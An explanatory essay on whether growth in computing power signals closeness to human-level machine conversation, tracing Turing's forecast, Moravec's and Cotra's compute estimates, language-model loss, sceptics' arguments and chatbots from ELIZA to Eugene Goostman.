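# Computing power as a sign of closeness to human-level conversation, and why the gap is hard to measure

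## Computing power, conversation and the Turing test: the basic terms

Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a computer performs, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. Since the first electronic computers, people have tried to judge from its growth how close machines were to conversing as people do, but the same growth can support opposite conclusions. Suppose computers are a million times faster than they were some decades ago and still cannot hold a conversation. Someone could reasonably say that they must be far from it, since a millionfold gain has not produced any conversation, or that they may be close, since the gain is so large and nobody knows how much more is needed.

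For decades nobody could settle this question, because machines could not hold a conversation. Now that they can, we can compare the old arguments with what happened. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment, published in 2026, in which interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side. They picked the best machine as the human more often than they picked the person.

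Parity is the point at which a machine does as well as people at a given ability, here conversation. The capability gap is the difference between what a machine can do and what people can do. There is no agreement on whether a good unit exists for measuring that gap.

### Compute and orders of magnitude

A computer's speed is the number of operations it carries out per second. The compute it uses is its speed multiplied by its running time. A machine that performs a billion operations a second for a thousand seconds uses a trillion operations of compute, and so does a machine that runs a thousand times faster for one second.

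The total compute for a present-day AI system consists of training compute and inference compute. Training compute is used to build the model. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, so it increases with every reply, and a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers uses more of it. This distinction matters when reading older forecasts, because a forecaster who compares the speed of a computer with the speed of a brain is estimating what it takes to run a mind, which leaves open what it takes to produce one.

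These numbers are so large that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Hardware trends are usually given in doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, which is about three orders of magnitude, so twenty doublings are about six. A millionfold gain therefore takes about forty years if speed doubles every two years, or about thirty if it doubles every eighteen months. Under steady growth every factor of ten takes equally long, so computers take as long to get from a millionth of some target to a hundred-thousandth as from a tenth of the target to the whole.

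According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, chief architect of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, in many cases far fewer. A single machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than three thousand years to complete 10²⁶ operations, so developers spread the work over many chips at once.

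### The Turing test and its parity line

The usual test of machine conversation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

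That criterion compares two error rates and has no fixed percentage. If a man misleads his interrogators in three games out of ten, a machine equals him by doing so in three out of ten. Later in the same paper, Turing restated the game with a man in the woman's place, and modern experimenters have simplified it further. In their three-party version, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at the same time, knows there is one of each, and must say which is the human.

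The pass rate is the share of these conversations in which the interrogator judges the machine to be the human. In the three-party form, parity is 50%, because an interrogator who cannot tell the two partners apart has to guess and will choose the machine half the time. This holds even if the interrogator thinks both partners sound like machines, since they still have to choose one. A pass rate of 30% means that interrogators usually identify the machine. A rate well above 50% means that they notice a real difference but misinterpret it, so the machine seems more human to them than the human does. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), strict indistinguishability means a pass rate of exactly 50%.

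In the two-party form, the interrogator has a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also mentioned this version, and likened it to an oral examination to find out whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by rote. Rapaport (2026) says in *Has AI Succeeded?* that language models typically face this version, and argues that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar ones.

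Parity is harder to define when an interrogator talks to only one partner at a time, because the interrogator may call everyone a machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen gave each interrogator five minutes with one partner. Interrogators judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, and the language model GPT-4 54% of the time. Jones and Bergen's explanation for the low human figure is that people who expect more of machines more readily mistake a person for one. If so, the score a machine needs for parity changes as machines improve. GPT-4 passed by Jones and Bergen's standard, because interrogators facing it did no better than chance. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a stricter standard, under which interrogators must judge the machine human as often as they judge real people human. GPT-4 fails that standard,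 since its 54% is below the 67% for real people. The three-party form includes a comparison with a real person, which is a good reason to prefer it.

A pass rate means little without the number of games played. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran a three-party variant of the test in which a machine imitated a particular person for that person's friends and colleagues. The interrogators chose the real person in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). This is weak evidence that they could detect the machine, because 20 tosses of a fair coin land at least that far from an even split about one time in four.

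### How a language model predicts text

The programs that interrogators now mistake for people are language models. A language model is trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow. To write a reply, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

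The standard score for such a model is its loss, the average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. One takes a passage, looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the lower the probability, the more a token adds. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, L. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) traces the measure to work by Jelinek and colleagues in 1977.

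Take the four-word text "The kettle is boiling", treat each word as one token, and suppose that a model gave the words these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| kettle | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| boiling | 0.10 | 2.303 |

The last column adds up to about 9.21. Dividing by four gives a loss of 2.303, and e to the power 2.303 is 10, so the perplexity is 10. One can also calculate it without logarithms by multiplying the four probabilities to get 1/10,000, taking the fourth root to get 1/10, and inverting that to get 10. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen among ten equally likely words at each step.

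Suppose that a better model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.40, because it makes better use of the word "kettle", and matches the first model on the other words. The product rises to 1/2,500, the loss falls to about 1.96 and the perplexity falls to about 7.1. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) likewise interprets a loss of 2 as a choice among roughly seven tokens. A small drop in the loss can therefore reflect a real gain in what the model has learned about the subjects people write about.

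Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes modern AI as based mostly on one process, training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. The equivalence comes from information theory. A good code gives short labels to likely texts and long labels to unlikely ones, so better predictions allow the text to be stored in fewer binary digits. Storing the kettle sentence would take about 13.3 binary digits with the first model above and about 11.3 with the second.

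Developers call this first stage of training pretraining. It produces a model that continues text, so a purely pretrained model may well follow a question with more questions, as on a page of exam problems, rather than an answer. Post-training then shapes the model to converse, follow instructions and reason. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

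So two models can have the same loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models from the AI company OpenAI, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a single score fitted statistically to a model's results on many tests. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Loss alone would not have shown most of the progress made in those years.

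### Turing's forecast of 1950

In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing wrote that he believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the game well. By "well" he meant that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

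Turing's forecast ties conversation to an amount of memory. The computer then working at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing was asking for about six thousand times more. He based his figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that only a small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest holding visual impressions. For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10⁹. He was less concerned about speed, since parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought they probably did not need to get any faster.

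Turing expected the software to be the hard part. "The problem is mainly one of programming", he wrote. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". (Sixty people at that rate, every day for fifty years, write about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill the store.) He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Training a language model is much closer to this method than to having sixty people write the program. But Turing assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's, and he did not estimate how much computing it would use.

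Turing's 70% figure was a prediction about the state of the art around the year 2000, as Wellyanto and colleagues point out, though later writers have often treated it as the test's pass mark. His criterion was the comparison of error rates described earlier. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time mistakes the machine for the human in 30% of games, well below the 50% at which the two would be chosen equally often. A machine could therefore have fulfilled Turing's prediction while most interrogators still identified it correctly. Jones and Bergen call the 30% mark arbitrary.

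By 2000, an ordinary desktop computer had more hard disk space than the 10⁹ binary digits (about 125 megabytes) that Turing had predicted. Machines' conversational ability did not improve as quickly as he predicted. Jones and Bergen presented their 2024 result as the first robust demonstration of a machine passing even the two-party test.

Forecasters disagreed about how to read a record like this, both before and after 2000. Some, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power, held that machines would match people once their hardware matched the brain, so the hardware trend could be used to predict when that would happen. Others replied that computing power had already grown by many orders of magnitude without producing intelligent conversation, so further growth was no sign of being close. Still others thought that the gap had been closing all along and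 that conversation was a poor measure of progress, because a machine does not seem human until it is nearly at parity.

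## The case that computing power sets the date

Moravec (1998) wrote in *Power and Presence* that "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". People who hold this view think researchers still have to find the right programs, but do so fairly soon after they get machines that can run them, because most ways of making a computer see, follow speech or converse are too slow even to try on a weak machine. If so, progress is limited by hardware, whose growth, unlike that of ideas, can be plotted on a graph.

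### Raw power

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) compares the state of AI with the early history of flight. An aircraft is very hard to build with a weak engine, but a strong engine can make up for a crude wing, and people who are already flying crude aircraft soon learn to build better ones. The paper treats the computers of the 1970s as weak engines. It argues that researchers spent their time looking for efficient solutions that might not exist, when a more powerful computer would have let them try several inefficient ones and keep the best.

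Moravec estimated how much power was missing by comparing the human brain with the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to an image of a million points. He reckoned that the human visual system carries out 10,000 such operations a second, which makes it 1.6 million times faster. A second estimate, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, also came to about a million PDP-10s. A thousand dollars already bought a machine not much weaker than a PDP-10, and he expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years. He therefore expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain by about 1986.

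John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, doubted this in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the computing power, and that existing computers might be enough if people programmed them well. He conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase. But on Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in nine hours. If only speed was missing, someone should have been able to demonstrate a program that could see slowly, but nobody could.

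Most of the computing goes into finding the program, which partly answers McCarthy. A researcher who waits nine hours for each picture can try very few programs, and a program that learns from examples needs a great many pictures.

The price forecast was far too optimistic. It implied that computing power equal to a PDP-10's, just under 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), would cost about a dollar in 1986. By Moravec's own later account, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990.

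### From the retina to the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, treats this as a forecast of human-level AI in about 2010, but Moravec gave that date for the hardware.

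Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked the estimate out again. He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand what it does and robot vision programs do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina gets through about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so matching the retina takes

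$$10^6 \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ images per second} = 10^9 \text{ instructions per second},$$

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The weak step in Moravec's estimate is the one from retina to brain. He scaled by volume, but he also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count gives a factor of only 1,000 and puts the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the volume-based estimate. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain computes about as intensively as the retina does.

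Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match it. That is a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the check gives his estimate little support.

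The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 100 million MIPS. Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he set the threshold at a machine costing about $1,000. AI programs then ran on about 500 MIPS and needed 200,000 times more, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if power doubled every year, the pace at the time, until 2024 if it doubled every eighteen months, and until 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec settled on the 2020s.

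Moravec later pushed the date back to between 2029 and 2039. According to Grace (2015), of the research project AI Impacts, he wrote in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found that hardware prices in 2015 roughly fitted the 1998 graph.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Anyone who thinks hardware sets the pace of AI has to explain why AI advanced so little between 1960 and 1990, while general computing power grew 100,000-fold. Moravec (1976) had already admitted in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that after thirty years, human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever".

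Moravec's explanation is that AI researchers did not benefit from the growth in computing power until the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, with generous defence funding, they worked on machines costing $10 million. In the 1970s they had $1 million machines, in the early 1980s $100,000 machines, and in the late 1980s $10,000 workstations. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing power, so a typical AI program kept running at about 1 MIPS, which he compares to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to each program began to double every year. Programs that read text and recognised speech appeared within the decade, along with vehicles that drove themselves across the country.

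The best evidence that computing power sets the date is chess, where programmers did get much more of it. Computer makers lent them their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs went from hopeless to world champion with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. But a chess program can obviously use more speed to look further ahead, while nobody in 1970 could have said how a conversation program should use it.

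Moravec's answer, as far as he had one, was learning. Programs for reading printed characters relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and became trainable once computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec expected this to continue. Big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would work through large sets of examples, and the makers would copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. Companies now build and distribute language models in a very similar way. Moravec did not calculate how much computation this would take, but on his figures such a factory computer would carry out about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about a tenth as many operations.

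Some AI researchers thought the hardware was already sufficient and only the concepts were missing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) conceded that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Typed conversation takes in a few bytes a second, so his argument is much weaker for the Turing test.

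### Other counts of the brain

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound and counted synapses, the connections between neurons, for an upper one:

$$10^{11} \text{ neurons} \times 5{,}000 \text{ synapses} \times 100 \text{ signals per second} \times 5 \text{ bits} \approx 10^{17}.$$

Bostrom also gave a separate date for the software, about 2012, by which time neuroscience might have worked out how the brain learns, though he called this a wild guess. He had little hope for backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, because it worked poorly with more than a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train language models.

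In 2001, according to Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The highest estimates that Grace collected come from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who asked what it would take to simulate a brain at different levels of biological detail.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Expected date of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | about 10¹² | 1986, for $1 million |
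| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | before 2010 in a supercomputer, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2024, in a supercomputer |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2023, for $1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | 2019 to 2087, for $1 million |

Moravec's own figure went up tenfold about every ten years, which by itself pushes the date back. The figures in the last row are for copying a person's neurons, which a machine may not need to do to converse. Without them, the range is still five orders of magnitude. Grace found that computing got ten times cheaper about every four years, and at that rate five orders of magnitude take twenty years.

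### Cotra's count of training compute

All these figures are for running a mind. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report made public by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the computing needed to train one. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), Cotra first estimated how much computing a human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network of that size with the methods of 2020. She lowered the requirement year by year to allow for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. The forecast date is when some project could afford the computing still required.

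Nobody knew how much training such a network would need, so Cotra used several guesses, the "anchors" of the title. A low anchor was the computing a single brain does while a person grows up. Others assumed a network of about the brain's size and varied how far ahead it had to plan, from seconds to years. The highest was all the computing that animal brains did during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low.

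Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the result was a roughly 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Her dates are later than Moravec's mostly because training a network takes vastly more operations than running it for a second, or even a year. Her target was also much harder than conversation, so a machine that passes a Turing test in the 2020s does not refute her forecast.

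### The scaling hypothesis

Another argument that computing power sets the pace doesn't depend on counting anything in the brain. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes intelligence as the product of simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a very large scale. On this view, networks become more intelligent as computing power makes that scale affordable, and nobody has to invent a special mechanism for each ability.

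GPT-3 prompted this argument. It had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but 117 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers). It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training, though no one had built that ability into it.

Gwern suggests how size alone could do this. A small network trained on a little text can lower its error by memorising. It may store a table of sums, which takes less room than a procedure for adding. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, so with enough text and a large enough network, the most efficient way to predict them all is to learn to add. Gwern thinks that learning from examples arose for the same reason, because it was the most efficient way to predict a great variety of tasks. This adds to Moravec's case a reason it lacked for why more computing should produce new abilities and not only faster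 versions of the old ones.

The blogger Nostalgebraist was not persuaded, and predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Nostalgebraist expected them to produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more easily, but thought this would achieve little.

### Operations and algorithms

Yudkowsky objects to all brain-based forecasts. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but know almost nothing about the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

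Yudkowsky compares computing power to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that they will use operations just as differently, and that this would be obvious if we knew how either of them produces intelligence.

I think the comparison gives the retina calculation slightly too little credit. Moravec did more than equate two quantities in the same unit. He found a task that nerve tissue and a program both perform, and used it to work out how much computing matches a given amount of tissue. No such conversion exists for whatever parts of the brain handle conversation, so the objection still holds for them.

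Defenders of Cotra's report answered that it was never meant to predict the exact date. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, reads the estimates as a soft upper bound. If a crude, wasteful way of building the machine becomes affordable in some year, he argues, somebody will probably have built it by then, either that way or a cheaper way, so paradigm changes can only make the date earlier.

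Yudkowsky had already objected that a crude method sets a bound only if it works, and he expected a scaled-up GPT to level off not very far beyond GPT-3. In *Biological Anchors external review*, Lin raises a related worry about the evolution anchor, that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search. The anchor also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved.

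Events have contradicted Yudkowsky on GPT. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) finds that the scaling trends mostly held and that nothing has replaced the basic approach. So the upper bound has survived so far, but it supports only half of the claim that hardware sets the date. It gives a year by which the machines should have arrived, but not how much earlier they may come.

### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

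By early 2026 Alexander no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He traces the error mainly to Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the measured rate was about 200%. With hardware growth included, the effective compute available for training grew 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected. Alexander estimates that it had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the expected rate and about 12 at the measured one. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

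Cotra's figure came largely from one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the number of operations needed to match a well-known 2012 classifier halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability. Later work found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where the easy gains are not yet used up. She had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

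The forecast of computing power was fairly good, but the forecast date was still about twenty years off because of the software, which is awkward for the view that hardware sets the date. The computing power also grew mainly because companies spent more money, not because chips got faster. Chips that double in speed every eighteen months improve 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year. The increase in spending fits Moravec's account of the past, since he blamed the long stall on shrinking budgets, but no one could have predicted it from a graph of chip prices.

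*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to Alexander, rejects the idea that the report's method was sound and only one input was wrong. It argues that averaging several guesses helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but a count dominated by nematodes doesn't measure what engineers need. The reply also points out that models that reason at length before answering improved AI without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander considers that change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky had expected AI well before 2050 because he thought somebody would find a new paradigm. The early date now looks right, but Alexander attributes it to the old paradigm.

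### A date that came out about right

Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast has held up well. If prices kept falling as Grace described in 2015, $1,000 bought Moravec's 100 million MIPS in about 2023. A language model first passed a two-party Turing test in an experiment published in 2024. Gwern wrote in 2020 that Moravec's forecasts "are holding up", and Karnofsky judged even the 1988 forecast impressively good for its kind.

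He does not deserve too much credit for the match, because the same style of reasoning led first to 1986, then to the 2020s, and then to the 2030s. The largest computers also passed his estimate of the brain's computing power long before any machine conversed well. Bostrom noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and that no dramatic breakthrough had followed. In 2008, Bostrom gave superintelligence less than an even chance of arriving by 2033.

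Moravec could reply that nobody was using Blue Gene/L for AI, and that he had said to wait for the $1,000 machine. But companies trained the successful language models on large numbers of expensive chips, a use of supercomputers he had thought too wasteful to happen. Grace had already questioned his $1,000 threshold, since a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million. A $1 million threshold moves his predicted date more than a decade earlier, to around 2010, when no machine could hold a conversation. So he got the right decade partly because his mistake about economics offset his optimism about software.

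Moravec had given a much vaguer date for conversation itself. He pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the highest peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

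## The case that faster machines have not brought intelligent conversation

Sceptics looked at the same growth in computing power and saw no reason to expect talking machines soon. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude since people began writing programs that hold conversations.
2. None of those programs has come to converse intelligently.
3. So the growth of computing power is no sign that intelligent conversation is near.

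The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Someone who agrees with Moravec can accept both and reply that machines are still a few factors of ten too slow. The sceptic also needs a reason to think that machines lack something other than speed.

### What speed leaves out

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report on whether machines would soon outdo people, that sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He also recalled the jet packs and domed cities that everyone could picture when he was a child, but that never came. Taken literally, his remark about processing power means only that speed is not enough. That is a weaker claim than the conclusion above, because speed could be insufficient and still be most of what is missing.

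Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, described a "reverse Moore's Law" in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it has used up the gains in hardware. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved, but he thought that "our core techniques and technologies for software simply haven't kept up with hardware". He saw no evidence that Moore's Law was steep enough to overcome this lag without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. He thought the most important question was whether software is unwieldy because programmers make mistakes or because of the nature of software itself.

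Lanier was writing about programs that people write line by line, and he made a good case about those. Language models largely get around the difficulty, because the program that trains one is fairly short and the training run sets the billions of numbers the model uses to produce its output. Lanier did not consider that computing power might take over much of the programming.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research since the 1960s, questioned whether it made sense to speak of progress at all. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) discusses what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as the first step on a path that leads to the goal. Climbing a hill, for example, gives nobody a reason to think that more climbing will bring them to the sky.

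This makes the sceptical argument harder to answer. Anyone who says that computers have covered seven of the ten orders of magnitude they need is assuming that more computing power leads to human-level conversation and that ten orders of magnitude is the amount required. On Dreyfus's view, even a real improvement in conversation programs would not have been evidence that they were close to that level. But a sceptic who rejects early successes as evidence of closeness cannot simply accept early failures as evidence of the opposite, and the failures were what convinced most people.

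### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

The record of failures starts with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 1966. ELIZA searches the user's sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has a few patterns for splitting the sentence into pieces, and each pattern has some stock replies with a gap for one of the pieces. The program changes "I" to "you" and "my" to "your", fills the gap and prints the result.

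Suppose the user types "I am worried about my exam". The program has no representation of what an exam is. It finds "I am", takes the words that follow, changes "my" to "your", and replies "How long have you been worried about your exam?" The next time the same pattern comes up, it uses the next reply on its list, so it does not repeat itself immediately. If it finds no keyword, it either returns to something the user mentioned earlier or prints a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

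Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's best-known script to imitate a psychotherapist because patients accept a therapist who seems to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose. The imitation worked better than Weizenbaum liked. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

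In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began to fund an annual Turing test contest, the Loebner Prize. At the first one, in Boston, each program had to converse on a single topic. Five of the ten judges took the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", which made many non sequiturs acceptable. Three judges took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a machine, one of them reasoning that no human would know so much. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber soon published a critique of the contest.

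The Loebner Prize organisers dropped the topic limits in 1995. In 2008 a program named Elbot convinced three of twelve judges that it was human in five-minute conversations, one vote short of the 30% threshold that people had taken from Turing's forecast. In *Mind vs. Machine* (2011), the writer Brian Christian describes taking part in 2009 as one of the humans. In 2010 the sessions lasted 25 minutes, and the winner, Suzette, convinced one judge in four. Loebner had also promised $25,000 for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. Nobody had won that money when the contest ended in 2019.

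Eugene Goostman received more press coverage than any of these programs. At a University of Reading event in 2014, it persuaded ten of the thirty judges (33%) that it was human, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The Daily Dot reported the pass mark as more than 30% in five-minute conversations, so the program would have failed with one fewer vote. Goostman's developers had started work on it in 2001, and it had already scored 29% in 2012. They presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave the judges an innocent explanation for its odd grammar and gaps in knowledge.

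OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) covers machine learning results from 1959 onwards and finds that the compute used for them doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in step with Moore's Law. The last column of the table below uses that rate to estimate the growth in computing power from 1966, extending the trend by two years for 2014.

| Year | Program | Judges who took it for a person | Conditions | Computing power (1966 = 1) |
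|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ELIZA | no contest | therapist's role | 1 |
| 1991 | PC Therapist | 5 of 10 | one topic | about 6,000 |
| 2008 | Elbot | 3 of 12 | 5 minutes | about 2 million |
| 2010 | Suzette | 1 of 4 | 25 minutes | about 4 million |
| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 10 of 30 | 5 minutes | about 17 million |

The tests used very few judges and their conditions differed, so the scores can't support a trend. But some of the strongest evidence a sceptic could have is that computing power grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period, while the last program relied on the same sort of trick as the first, which was to present a character whose ignorance needs no explaining.

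### The bet between Kapor and Kurzweil

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kapor's reasons in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) have little to do with computer speed. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, and Kapor argued that people learn most of what they know through their bodies, senses and feelings. Much of this knowledge has never been put into words. Kurzweil planned to have the machine read scanned books, but Kapor objected that the books would not contain this unwritten knowledge, and that a clever judge would keep asking questions until the gap showed. He also doubted that the brain works like a computer at all, and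 compared the idea with older metaphors such as the telephone switchboard.

This argument gives the best reason of all the sceptical arguments for premise 2 to stay true, since no amount of computing power can extract from a text what is not there. Kurzweil answered in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that machines would have bodies too, both real and virtual, but machines did not need bodies to pass a short test. Developers trained language models mostly on written text, which is close to what Kurzweil had proposed, and interrogators now mistake them for people. Either people have written down more of their tacit knowledge than Kapor thought, or a few minutes of chat do not require much of it.

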